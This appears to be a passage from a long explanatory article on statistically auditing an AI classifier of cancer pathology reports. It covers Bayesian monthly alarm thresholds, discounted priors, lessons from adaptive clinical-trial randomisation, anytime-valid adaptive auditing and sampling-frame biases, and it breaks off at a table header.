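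Another registry has adapted the British Columbia models. Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions*, retrained them on reports from Newfoundland and Labrador, where the combined system recognised 99% of reportable tumours in testing. The main test sets had a realistic mix of cases, unlike the test set in British Columbia's first attempt, which gave misleading results. Even so, Simkin and colleagues say experts will need to keep validating the models once they are in routine use.

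## What would a monthly audit with Bayesian decision rules look like?

Before reviewers read the first report, a monthly audit with Bayesian rules would fix how many errors in a batch should raise an alarm. The British Columbia registry's monthly batches had no such threshold, and many other AI tools have no plan for monitoring after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had such a plan.

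The protocol below is an illustration for a system like the registry's, and the registry has not adopted it. Each calculation assumes that the system's accuracy stays constant, but a real system's accuracy might change.

### What to measure, and on how many reports

The protocol measures the share of reportable tumours that the system recognises. The expected accuracy is 98% and the performance floor is 96%. Errors are easier to count, and the equivalent error rates are 2% expected and 4% at most.

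Each month, reviewers read randomly chosen flagged reports until they have found 126 reportable tumours. About 70% of flagged reports are reportable, so this takes about 180 reports, or three hours at one minute per report. When a reviewer and the system disagree, a second expert decides.

Auditors in other fields choose how many items to check by deciding which levels of quality they need to tell apart. Factories developed this method, lot quality assurance sampling, to accept or reject batches of goods. As *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* explains, the auditor sets a good and a bad level of quality and the acceptable risk of misclassifying each, and these determine the sample size and the number of defects that fails a batch. *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* applied the method to HIV clinics, comparing patients'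 treatment cards with the clinic's register. To tell 95% agreement from 85%, with error risks of 10% and 5%, auditors had to check 76 cards, and seven or more discrepancies triggered a full review.

Telling 98% from 96% with the same risks would take more than 600 reports. A monthly batch of 126 is too small for that, so the protocol also needs a verdict based on the whole year's reports.

### Turning a probability into a count

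The protocol starts each month with a uniform prior on the error rate, Beta(1, 1). If the system makes x errors in 126 reports, the posterior is Beta(1+x, 127−x), and the probability that the error rate is above 4% is

Σ C(127, k) × 0.04^k × 0.96^(127−k), summed from k = 0 to k = x.

| Errors in 126 reports | Probability that accuracy is below 96% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 7 | 86% |
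| 8 | 93% |
| 9 | 97% |

Trialists use rules of this kind to protect patients from side effects. Thall (2025), in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, recommends closing an arm when the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds a limit passes a threshold, usually between 80% and 95%. In a trial of engineered cells for a complication of stem cell transplants, the limit was 30% and the threshold was 90%, so the investigators would close an arm if 3 of its first 4 patients, 5 of the first 8 or 6 of the first 12 had severe side effects.

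In the audit, a 95% threshold triggers an alarm at nine errors and an 80% threshold triggers one at seven. Moving from one end of Thall's usual range to the other therefore changes the alarm point by only two errors a month.

### How often each rule would raise an alarm

The table gives the exact binomial probability of an alarm in any one month. The last column includes a rule for extra sampling, explained below.

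| True accuracy | Alarm at 7 errors | Alarm at 9 errors | Alarm at 9, second batch at 7 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 97% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 96% | 24% | 7% | 15% |
| 94% | 64% | 34% | 59% |
| 90% | 97% | 89% | 97% |
| 85% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Either simple rule would detect a collapse to 85% accuracy, like that of the registry's first model, almost at once, but the two differ on small falls. If accuracy is 96%, the seven-error rule raises an alarm in about one month in four, and the nine-error rule in about one in fifteen. At that accuracy, the chance of no alarm in a whole year is 4% under the seven-error rule and 44% under the nine-error rule. But when accuracy is 98%, the seven-error rule has a 15% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 1% for the nine-error rule.

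The nine-error rule rarely catches a fall to 96% because the 96% floor is also the accuracy it tests against. When a system's accuracy is exactly 96%, its results are about as likely to look better than that as worse, so they seldom give a 95% probability that accuracy is below the floor. To catch such a system, auditors can lower the 95% threshold or test against a higher accuracy. The two changes can produce the same rule, since seven errors also give a 96% probability that accuracy is below 97%.

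As in drug trials, many alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low, and *New tools for evaluating LQAS survey designs* warns that people who use lot quality sampling often confuse the two. Suppose the system's accuracy is 96% in 5% of months and 98% in the rest. The seven-error rule would raise an alarm in only 1.4% of the months at 98% accuracy, yet only 48% of its alarms would be genuine. Under the nine-error rule, 77% would be genuine. A registry that expected its system to fail rarely might therefore prefer the nine-error rule.

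### A second batch when the result is unclear

*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review for pathology departments, recommends defining both warning and stop thresholds. The protocol can do this by treating seven or eight errors as a warning and nine or more as an alarm. After a warning, reviewers immediately check another 126 reportable tumours and raise an alarm if the two batches together contain at least 13 errors. With that many errors, the probability that accuracy is below 96% is at least 86%.

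This rule would raise a false alarm in about 2% of years, compared with 15% for the simple seven-error rule. It would have a 15% chance each month of catching a fall to 96%, compared with 7% for the simple nine-error rule. An alarm at eight errors, with no second batch, would do worse on both counts, raising a false alarm in 5% of years and having a 13% chance each month of catching that fall. The second batch adds little work, because a sound system would need one in only about one month in 80.

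### How much should the test set count?

The uniform prior ignores what the developers learned from testing. The registry's first model was 98% accurate on reportable tumours in a test set of 8,000 of the 40,000 reports the team had collected. If the registry gave each test report the same weight as an audited one, the prior on the error rate would be Beta(160, 7840).

Suppose reviewers then found 19 errors in 126, as they would expect at 85% accuracy. The estimated error rate would be

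(160 + 19) / (8,000 + 126) = 2.2%,

well within the 4% limit. (Only some of the 8,000 were reportable tumours, but counting 5,000 would give 2.3%.) Even if the system misclassified every report in the batch, the estimate would be only 3.5%, so no monthly result could raise an alarm. With 19 errors every month, the estimate would not pass 4% until the twelfth month.

The prior fails because its weight is based on the test set's size rather than its relevance, and this test set had an unrealistic mix of cases. Thall gives a similar example from a trial. An investigator is confident that 80% of patients will respond and gives that belief the weight of 100 patients. If none of the first 20 patients responds, the estimated response rate is still 67%. Thall recommends that priors in small trials carry the weight of one patient, or two at most.

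A registry can discount the test set instead of discarding it. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a simple way to do this, by multiplying both numbers in the beta prior by a fraction r. With r set to 1/80, Beta(160, 7840) becomes Beta(2, 98), which still has a mean error rate of 2% but has the weight of only 100 reports. After 19 errors in 126 reports, the estimated error rate is 21/226, or 9.3%. Statisticians call the discounted prior a power prior because it raises the likelihood of the old data to the power r.

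*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* notes that the fraction is difficult to choose. Nothing in the test set indicates that 1/80 is right, and even at that fraction the prior raises the 95% threshold from nine errors to 13. With a threshold of 13, a fall to 85% would raise an alarm in 95% of months, but a fall to 96% would do so in only 0.2%.

With a mixture prior, the new results determine how much the old ones count, so the registry doesn't have to choose a fixed discount. It might give equal initial weight to the full test-set prior and the uniform prior. Bayes' rule shifts weight towards whichever prior better predicted the new results. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* interprets the weight on the vague prior as the probability that the old and new data conflict.

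With two errors in 126, the test set would have 97% of the weight, and with 19 it would have almost none. The FDA calls this kind of approach dynamic discounting and notes that it offers some protection when the prior and the data disagree. But it protects much less against small disagreements. With five errors in 126, the raw error rate is 4.0%, yet the test set would keep 90% of the weight and the estimate would be only 2.3%.

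| Prior on the error rate | Estimate after 19 errors in 126 | Errors needed for a 95% probability that accuracy is below 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 15.6% | 9 |
| 2% errors, worth one report | 15.0% | 10 |
| Test set discounted to 100 reports | 9.3% | 13 |
| Equal mixture of uniform and full test set | 15.6% | 10 |
| Full test set | 2.2% | No number is enough |

A weak prior is probably best for the monthly alarm. The audit is partly meant to check whether the test results were misleading, so it makes little sense to use them as evidence that the system is sound. They are more useful in planning, for estimating the expected accuracy and choosing which scenarios to calculate.

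### Ending or extending the year's audit

After twelve months, reviewers will have checked 1,512 reportable tumours. Under the protocol, the system passes if there is at least a 95% probability that its accuracy over the year was above 96%. With a uniform prior, it passes if it made 47 errors or fewer. A system that is 98% accurate would pass more than 99% of the time, compared with 63% for one that is 97% accurate and 4% for one that is exactly 96% accurate.

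If reviewers found 73 or more errors, the probability that accuracy was below the floor would be at least 95%. A count from 48 to 72 would be inconclusive. The registry can use a predictive probability to spot a likely unclear result while there is still time to read more reports. The table uses the beta-binomial formula to calculate predictive probabilities after eight months, when reviewers have checked 1,008 reportable tumours and have 504 left.

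| Errors so far | Probability that accuracy is above 96% | Further errors allowed | Predictive probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% | 27 | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 99% | 22 | 98% |
| 30 | 95% | 17 | 69% |
| 35 | 78% | 12 | 14% |
| 40 | 48% | 7 | under 1% |

With 20 errors, the last four batches have almost no chance of changing the verdict, so the registry could declare a pass in month eight. It would still need monthly batches for the alarm, so it would save less than a trial that stops enrolling.

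With 40 errors, the system has almost no chance of passing, even though its performance is nearly as likely to be above the floor as below it. The registry would do better to look for the cause of the errors now than to wait four months for a result it can already predict.

With 35 errors, the system is probably good enough but unlikely to pass. The 2022 review by Ryan and colleagues mentions trials that continue recruiting if the planned sample gives no clear answer. An audit could do the same by doubling its last four batches. The system would then pass with 65 errors or fewer in 2,016 results. This would raise the predictive probability of passing from 14% to 27%. The gain is modest because the system's accuracy may be close to 96%, in which case more results would not help it pass.

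The protocol includes this check only once. Kim, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-Based Approaches to Quality Improvement*, suggest that health services using adaptive designs wait for a minimum amount of data before the first analysis, because early results fluctuate. They prefer to set this minimum as a number of results when it is uncertain how fast data will arrive. For the registry, that would mean checking after 1,008 reportable tumours, even if staff shortages meant that number wasn't reached until October.

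### Why small batches need exact calculations

Many published evaluations of language models report a 95% confidence interval based on the normal distribution, calculated by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. This works well with thousands of results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the method on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

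The approximation is worst when accuracy is close to 100%, as it should be in this audit. A system with 98% accuracy makes no errors in about 8% of batches. For those batches, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the auditors had proved the system perfect. The posterior from a uniform prior gives a more sensible 95% interval, from 97.1% to just under 100%.

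With two errors, the normal interval runs from 96.2% to 100.6%. The upper end is impossible, but the lower end is more dangerous because it is above the performance floor, so an auditor who relied on it would conclude from a single batch that the system was good enough. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with Bayesian ones, runs from 94.4% to 99.6%. It avoids the problem by calculating the standard error separately for each possible true accuracy and keeping those compatible with the result.

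The protocol's alarm rules avoid the approximation because they are calculated from exact binomial and beta probabilities. But these probabilities assume that errors are independent. If one laboratory changes its template and the system misreads all of that laboratory's reports, the errors will cluster, and the number per batch will vary more than the binomial formula predicts. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem in tests with several questions about the same passage. At small sample sizes, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters gave reliable intervals.

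### Classes and subgroups

Dividing a monthly batch by class leaves even fewer cases for each estimate. If reviewers stopped after reading 126 flagged reports, rather than after finding 126 reportable tumours, about 88 would be reportable and 38 would not. One month's estimate of the second system's accuracy on non-reportable tumours would then be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, assuming the expected accuracy of 92%.

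Accuracy is even harder to monitor by tumour type. The registry's later system sorts tumours into nineteen groups, so a batch of 126 contains fewer than seven per group on average. Even if the system gets all seven tumours in a group right, a uniform prior leaves a 5% chance that its accuracy for that group is below 69%. Checking each group separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nineteen independent checks each had a 1% false alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm in 17% of months.

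A hierarchical model can stabilize the estimates by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall average, on the assumption that the groups are similar. The FDA has used such models to compare a drug's effects in different groups of patients. But its draft guidance says the assumption may be unsuitable if there is reason beforehand to expect a particular group to differ.

Rare tumours are often such a group, because the system has seen few examples in training. Suppose it misclassifies three of seven tumours in a rare group, an error rate of 43%. If the statistical model gives the overall error rate of 2% the weight of 20 reports, the estimate for the group falls to 13%. It would be safer to count errors separately for the groups that matter most, and to accumulate them over several months before judging the system's accuracy.

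## Can an audit choose its cases as results come in?

An auditor can send expert reviewers to the records where the AI system seems most likely to be wrong, and change that choice as results arrive. This finds failures sooner than random sampling, but it distorts estimates of average accuracy and makes it hard to clear a sound system early. Trialists have long argued about a similar method, response-adaptive randomisation, in which earlier patients' outcomes change later patients' chances of being assigned each treatment. The leukaemia trial that closed two of its arms used this method.

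### Steering patients towards the better treatment

W. R. Thompson proposed the first such rule in 1933, fifteen years before the streptomycin trial. Under his rule, the next patient receives treatment A with a probability equal to the current Bayesian probability that A is better. Suppose 6 of 10 patients have recovered on A and 4 of 10 on B. With uniform priors, A has an 80% probability of being better, so the next patient has an 80% chance of receiving it. Thompson hoped for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

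Berry came to the problem through the multi-armed bandit, a puzzle about a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull can earn money and teaches the gambler about that machine, but the machine that looks best now may not be the one most worth learning about.

Berry's example of a doctor with four patients and two unknown treatments shows how the two aims interact. The first patient can receive either treatment and has a 1/2 chance of success. If treatment A succeeds, its estimated success rate rises to 2/3, so the second patient should also receive A. If A fails, the second patient should receive B, whose estimated rate is still 1/2. The second patient's overall chance of success is therefore 7/12.

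Suppose A succeeds and then fails. Both treatments now have an estimated success rate of 1/2, but the third patient should receive B, because the doctor knows less about it. If B succeeds, the fourth patient can receive a treatment with an estimated success rate of 2/3. A success with A instead would have raised its rate only to 3/5.

Berry's 5/9 is actually the average success rate for three patients, compared with 1/2 for a doctor who ignores the results. Following every branch for four patients gives 41/72, or 57%, so the argument for adapting is slightly stronger than it would be with Berry's figure.

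Berry applied the idea in I-SPY 2, a breast cancer platform trial that tested 23 experimental therapies from 2010 to 2022. The investigators used three tumour markers to divide patients into eight subtypes. Each month they updated the assignment probabilities within each subtype to favour the therapies that were doing better there. They did not look for the optimal bandit strategy because it would have been impossible to compute with so many therapies and such slow outcomes, and because it would have removed randomisation, which regulators and the 18 participating drug companies wanted.

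Nine therapies, including neratinib, did well enough to graduate, meaning they were ready for a larger confirmatory trial. The cancer had disappeared by the time of surgery in 37% of patients who received neratinib, compared with 20% of control patients. Berry estimates that the neratinib figure would have been 27% if the trial had assigned the drug evenly across subtypes, and so attributes 7 points of the 17-point difference to the drug and 10 to adaptive randomisation.

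That division probably overstates what patients gained. Adaptive randomisation assigned neratinib mainly to patients in the subtypes where it worked best. In one of these subtypes the control treatment also had a high success rate, 33%, so some of those patients would have done well on either treatment. Berry, however, argues that the true benefit was even larger, because most patients steered away from neratinib received other experimental therapies that may have suited them better.

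### The case against adaptive randomisation

An early trial damaged the method's reputation. In 1985, investigators tested ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, in critically ill newborns. They chose each baby's treatment by drawing a ball from an urn and changed the mix of balls after each result. Eleven babies received ECMO and survived, and one received conventional treatment and died. The result convinced few people because there was only one control patient, and other investigators later ran a second trial with fixed randomisation. *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some people in clinical research still associate adaptive designs with that controversy.

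Very unequal arms also reduce power. If 200 patients are split 180 to 20 instead of 100 to 100, the estimated difference between the treatments is about two-thirds more uncertain, because the smaller arm has so few patients.

Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial of up to 200 patients with success rates of 25% and 35%. Thompson's rule put an average of 66 more patients on the better treatment. But in 14% of trials, it put at least 20 more on the worse one, usually because the better treatment had an unlucky start and then received too few patients for its results to recover. Trials using Thompson's rule found the better treatment 30% of the time, and had an 18% Type I error rate when the treatments were equal. A group sequential design with equal randomisation found the better treatment 34% of the time and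 had a 5% error rate. Much of the excess error came from checking the results after every patient, since equal randomisation with the same checks had an error rate of 24%.

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) reply in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that critics often judge the whole method by Thompson's rule and its close relatives. They compared several rules in a 200-patient trial with the same success rates and no early stopping. One alternative assigns patients roughly in proportion to the square roots of the estimated success rates.

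| Assignment rule | Average extra patients on the better treatment | Chance of more than 20 extra on the worse one | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Thompson's rule | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Square-root rule | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |
| Best treatment known in advance | 200 | 0% | 70 |

The square-root rule nearly eliminates the risk of a large imbalance in the wrong direction, but it produces only one more success than assigning by coin toss. Thompson's rule achieves half of the possible gain in successes, but it has about twice the coin toss's risk of such an imbalance.

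Supporters of the square-root rule argue that it also reduces the number of patients a trial needs and the number of treatment failures. In 2011, the statisticians Korn and Freidlin concluded from simulations that adaptive randomisation offered trial patients little or no benefit. A reply by three other statisticians missed the journal's deadline and was not published until Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) included it in *A historical note*. With success rates of 20% and 35%, equal randomisation needed 219 patients for 80% power and produced 159 treatment failures, while a version of the square-root rule needed 210 patients and produced 150.

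Most of that reduction comes from the smaller trial. Equal randomisation of 210 patients would produce about 152 failures, so only about two of the nine avoided failures are due to better assignment. The nine patients no longer needed would still be ill and receive treatment elsewhere.

The case for adaptive randomisation is stronger when a trial has many arms, because investigators can move patients away from several poor treatments at once. Berry considers Thompson's rule much more useful in such trials. Robertson and colleagues cite two studies in which a Bayesian rule of this kind had more power than a conventional multi-arm design when only one treatment worked.

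Changes over time are a more serious problem because they can make one of two equally good treatments look better. Thall and colleagues repeated their simulation with success rates that rose by 20 percentage points on both treatments during the trial. The Type I error rate rose from 18% to 36% under Thompson's rule and from 5% to 8% under the group sequential design.

The size of the problem again depends on the rule. In a 100-patient example that Robertson and colleagues describe, success rates rose by 24 points. The error rate stayed just above 5% under the square-root rule, but rose from 5% to nearly 25% under a rule designed to benefit as many patients as possible. Comparing treatments within each period corrects for the trend, but usually reduces power somewhat.

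### Steering reviewers towards failures

An adaptive audit directs reviewers towards the records on which the system fails, much as an adaptive trial assigns more patients to the treatment that works. An auditor faces less conflict than a doctor between helping current patients and learning, because reading a suspect record shows where the system is weak and may also uncover an error that staff can correct for that patient.

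The auditor still has to explore. Thall and colleagues note that a rule that always picks the option with the best record so far can get stuck on an inferior one. Similarly, an auditor who returned only to the kinds of report where reviewers had already found errors could miss a worse problem elsewhere.

Steering also makes the raw results misleading. Suppose a system handles 1,000 reports in a month. It is right on 98% of the 900 routine reports and 70% of the 100 unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 95.2%. An auditor who suspects a problem has reviewers read 50 of each kind. The reviewers can expect to find the system right on 49 routine reports and 35 unusual ones, which looks like 84% accuracy.

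The auditor can correct this by weighting each report by the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimate is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the number of reports the system handled, yᵢ is 1 if the system was right on sampled report i and 0 if it was wrong, and πᵢ is the probability that the auditor would select that report. Each routine report had a 1 in 18 chance and counts as 18 reports. Each unusual report had a 1 in 2 chance and counts as two. The estimate is then

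(49 × 18 + 35 × 2) / 1,000 = 95.2%.

In this example, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from a random sample of 100, with an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points either way. The auditor also learns much more about the unusual reports, since a random sample would include only about ten of them. A more extreme split of 10 routine reports and 90 unusual ones would roughly double the uncertainty about overall accuracy, because each sampled routine report would have to represent 90 routine reports.

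An auditor can change the selection probabilities as results arrive, provided they are recorded before each draw. If a reviewer instead picks out reports that look suspicious, the probabilities are unknown and the results can't be weighted correctly. Weighting also can't show how the system performed on kinds of report that had no chance of selection.

Adaptive selection can also bias the estimate for a single group of records. Robertson and colleagues give a formula for the bias in a treatment's estimated success rate p̂ when the number of patients assigned to it, N, depends on the results:

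bias = −Cov(N, p̂) / E(N).

Trials that favour successful treatments tend to underestimate success rates, because a treatment with an unlucky start gets few further patients to correct the impression. An audit that favours failures tends to overestimate accuracy, because it reviews more cases when early accuracy looks low. Suppose reviewers read ten records from a group on which the system is 90% accurate, and read ten more only if they find at least two errors. Their estimates will average 91.7%, because the extra records tend to raise estimates that started too low, while estimates that started too high are left uncorrected.

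### Two opposed hypotheses

If an adaptive sample cannot easily measure average accuracy, the audit needs to answer a different question. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test whether the system has a failure mode, which they define as a sufficiently common group of cases on which its accuracy is below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of cases to count.

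They test two opposed null hypotheses:

- **The model's null** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system has failed the audit.
- **The auditor's null** is that, within an agreed budget of m cases, the auditor's way of choosing cases will settle on groups where accuracy is below the threshold. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

Each test uses an e-process, with the auditor as the bettor. Before each review, the auditor picks a group of cases and draws one case from it at random. Suppose the threshold is 83% and the auditor bets that the system's accuracy on the chosen groups is 73%. An error multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.27/0.17, or 1.59, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.73/0.83, or 0.88. If the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value, the system fails the test. By Ville's inequality, the chance of failing is at most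 5% if accuracy is at least 83% in every group the auditor could choose.

If the auditor finds a group with 58% accuracy and keeps sampling from it, this bet usually needs 25 to 30 reviews. Betting on 58% from the start would take about 20. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested a version that adjusts the bet as results come in. Another version spreads the stake over many possible starting points, because an auditor may need time to find the weak group. The version that combined both changes detected failures best.

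Zhou and colleagues say the two tests generalise the boundaries that trials use to stop for efficacy or futility. The tests concern every sufficiently large group, rather than the average effect of a treatment as in a trial. The auditor can run both tests without correcting for multiple tests, because the two null hypotheses cannot both be true.

A test can fail a system at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can pass one with useful power before the auditor reaches case m. A test with a 5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing even a flawless system before then.

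The proof compares two auditors, one who will find a failure mode at case m and one who never will. Before case m, both may choose the same groups and see the same results, so a test must give the same result for both. If the test passed the system more than 5% of the time for the second auditor, it would also do so for the first, and exceed its error limit.

The test for a pass therefore starts counting evidence at case m. With an 83% threshold, even the largest bet multiplies the auditor's wealth by only 1/0.83, or 1.20, after a correct answer, so a pass takes at least 17 correct answers in a row from that point. The monthly protocol could declare a pass in month eight because it sampled at random and assumed constant accuracy, so it could use the first eight months to predict the last four. An adaptive auditor's early results are a poor guide to later ones because the auditor may next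 choose cases where the AI is less accurate.

### Auditing a system that reads clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on 448 science questions with simulated answers. They made the system worse at chemistry and set the threshold at 85%. Auditors who chose questions as results came in found the failure more often than those with a fixed sampling plan. An auditor who already knew where the failure was could prove it with 15 to 25 answers.

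They then used real results from a language-model system that extracts social information from hospital notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing or uses drugs. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 answers to compare with the system's. The system agreed with the experts on 88% overall, ranging from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. With the threshold at 83%, 11 of the 28 categories were below it.

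Each simulated audit began with 20 randomly chosen annotations. A pass became possible only after 40 annotations, and the audit ended without a verdict if it reached 400, about 18% of those available. Zhou and colleagues ran each method 40 times.

After every annotation, the adaptive auditor retrained a set of small neural networks to predict, from the text of the note and the definition of the category, where the system would be wrong. If the networks predicted that accuracy was below the threshold in some group of at least 5% of cases, the auditor sampled from the worst such group. Otherwise, it sampled cases where accuracy was still uncertain and might be low.

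The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it. The method with both betting improvements again detected failure most often and needed the fewest annotations, apart from an auditor told in advance which categories were weak. But the 11 weak categories made up 39% of the answers, so they were fairly easy to find. A cancer registry whose model fails only on one rare tumour would be a harder test.

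### Why a pass depends on the auditor

When a system fails the audit, reviewers have found errors, and those errors are real even if the auditor is weak. A pass means only that this auditor's method did not settle on a failure mode. For example, an auditor who sampled the clinical-notes answers at random would see about 88% accuracy, which is above the 83% threshold. The auditor would eventually pass the system, probably after about 300 annotations, even though 11 categories were below that threshold.

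This happened in the science-question experiment, where auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues note that such a pass is mathematically correct but easy to mistake for evidence that the system is reliable everywhere. They prove that a pass supports that conclusion only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor is certain to eventually find any failure mode that exists. Real audits have limited budgets, so anyone relying on a pass needs to know how the auditor searched and for how long.

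Zhou and colleagues suggest combining experts' suspicions with automated searches. At the British Columbia registry, an expert might suspect the model's sarcoma label, which was right only 25% of the time. With the 83% threshold and a bet on 73%, about ten reports with that label would usually be enough to prove the failure. The registry would still need its random monthly batch to measure overall accuracy, and would have to keep the reports sampled on suspicion out of that batch's error count, because they could trigger a false alarm.

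## How does sampling records for an audit differ from enrolling patients?

Trial investigators have to wait for eligible patients who agree to take part, while an auditor draws from records that already exist. The British Columbia registry's older filter, eMaRC, flags about 10,600 reports a month, and an auditor can then read any number of them on any day.

Trial investigators and auditors can draw different conclusions because they use randomization differently. Trial patients are seldom a random sample of people with the disease (the streptomycin trial took only those aged 15 to 30), so investigators rely on random assignment to make the comparison fair among the patients they have. An auditor selects reports at random, so 180 can represent all 10,600 in the file. The audit can't show what reports outside the file are like or whether the system benefits patients.

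### Two readings of one report

A trial patient usually receives one treatment, but an AI system and an expert can both read the same report. Suppose a panel with plenty of time determines the correct answer for 1,000 reports, with these results:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 950 | 15 |
| System wrong | 25 | 10 |

Of 1,000 reports, the system is right on 965 and the expert on 975, a difference of one percentage point. The difference comes entirely from the 40 reports on which only one of them is right, the expert on 25 and the system on 15. With a uniform prior, these counts give a posterior of Beta(26, 16) for the expert's share of such reports, and a 94% probability that the expert is the better reader. The other 960 reports affect only the size of the difference. If the same 40 disagreements had come from 100,000 reports, the probability would still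 be 94%, but the difference would be 0.01 percentage points.

If the panel reads only the 40 disagreements, it can measure the difference, but the 10 reports that both got wrong will pass as correct, and the system will appear to be 97.5% accurate instead of 96.5%. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reviewing a random sample of agreements as well. The monthly protocol described earlier, in which a second expert settles disagreements, would need the same addition.

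Two readers can be equally accurate but wrong on different reports. If the expert and the system had each been right on 20 of the 40 disagreements, replacing the expert with the system would leave accuracy unchanged but change the answer on 40 reports. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) notes that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as overlooking a second abnormality after finding the first. An AI system does not stop searching after finding one abnormality, so its errors will probably affect different patients and may have different consequences.

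### Several records from one patient

A trial normally counts each patient once, but a file may hold several reports on the same person. If the system misreads one of them, it may well misread the others for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of records by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of records per patient and ρ measures how alike the results within a patient are. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if the system gets either all of a patient's records right or all of them wrong.

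The British Columbia dataset averages 4.3 reports per patient, so an auditor who picked 40 patients and read all their reports would read 172. If ρ were 0.5, these would carry as much information as 65 unrelated reports, and an analysis that treated all 172 as unrelated would understate the uncertainty.

An auditor who draws single reports at random from a whole month's file mostly avoids the problem of repeated patients, because few will appear twice. But differences between groups of reports still matter when predicting the system's accuracy in another place or a later month. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sorts reports for the Kentucky Cancer Registry. They found that its false positive rate varied between the facilities that sent the reports, and that this variation was unrelated to how many reports each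 facility sent. They suggest that the rate may vary because laboratories word their reports differently or because some see unusual mixes of cancers. Reading another thousand reports from one laboratory would reveal little about the model's accuracy at a laboratory that joins next year.

### Records that the auditor cannot draw

The sampling frame is the set of records from which an audit can draw. The British Columbia registry sampled its frame well, because reviewers read both the reports its language model kept and those it removed. However, the frame left out any cancer that eMaRC had missed.

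If eMaRC misses 1% of reportable tumours, about 900 reports a year fall outside the sampling frame. These are scattered among roughly 443,000 unflagged reports, so reviewers who read 1,506 of those at random would expect to find about three. A registry short of reviewers might understandably leave the unflagged reports out of its audit. The audit would then measure the language model's accuracy on the reports eMaRC passes to it, not the accuracy of the two programs together.

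Until November 2023, an outside company's filter discarded Kentucky reports before they reached the registry, so nobody at the registry could check its rejections. Most facilities now send all their reports, and the registry filters them with a model trained in Seattle. Hands and colleagues tested a replacement trained on Kentucky reports. They randomly drew about half of their 418,166 test reports from those the Seattle model had rejected, so that the test set would resemble the incoming reports.

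But nobody had read those rejected reports, and the test counted them all as non-reportable. So if both models rejected the same cancer, the test scored the new one as correct. A separate blinded review included 243 of the rejected reports and found none that was reportable. With a uniform prior, this gives a 95% probability that fewer than 1.2% of the rejected reports were cancers the registry should have recorded. That rate is low, but 1.2% of some 209,000 reports is about 2,500, and the test counted only 478 misses by the new model. The new model might have caught some of these cancers, if there were any, but the test could not have scored those results as correct.

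Clinicians can also narrow the sampling frame by choosing when to use a system. If doctors consult it only about difficult patients, an audit of its output measures its accuracy only on those patients.

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the diagnosis is known only for selected patients. AI models can detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test, but confirming it requires an echocardiogram, which doctors order mainly when they suspect a problem. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 40% of the patients sent for an echocardiogram have the disease, 84% of the model's warnings among them will be correct. If 5% of all patients who have an electrocardiogram have the disease, only 30% of the warnings in that larger group will be correct.

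### Checking only what the system flags

Reviewers often check only the cases that an AI system flags, because they expect to find disease there. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes the resulting error, which can be large.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans show cancer. The system flags 600 scans, 160 with cancer and 440 without, so it misses 40 cancers. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy scans it does not flag, is 96%. Reviewers who read only the 600 flagged scans will see all 440 false alarms but none of the 40 missed cancers.

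Now suppose they also read a random 5% of the 9,400 unflagged scans. They can expect to find 2 missed cancers among those 470. If they simply pool the 470 scans with the flagged ones, they will still overestimate sensitivity, because each unflagged scan they read represents 20. Giving each of those scans a weight of 20 corrects the overestimate. Auditors must weight records this way whenever some were more likely to be selected than others.

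| What reviewers read | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
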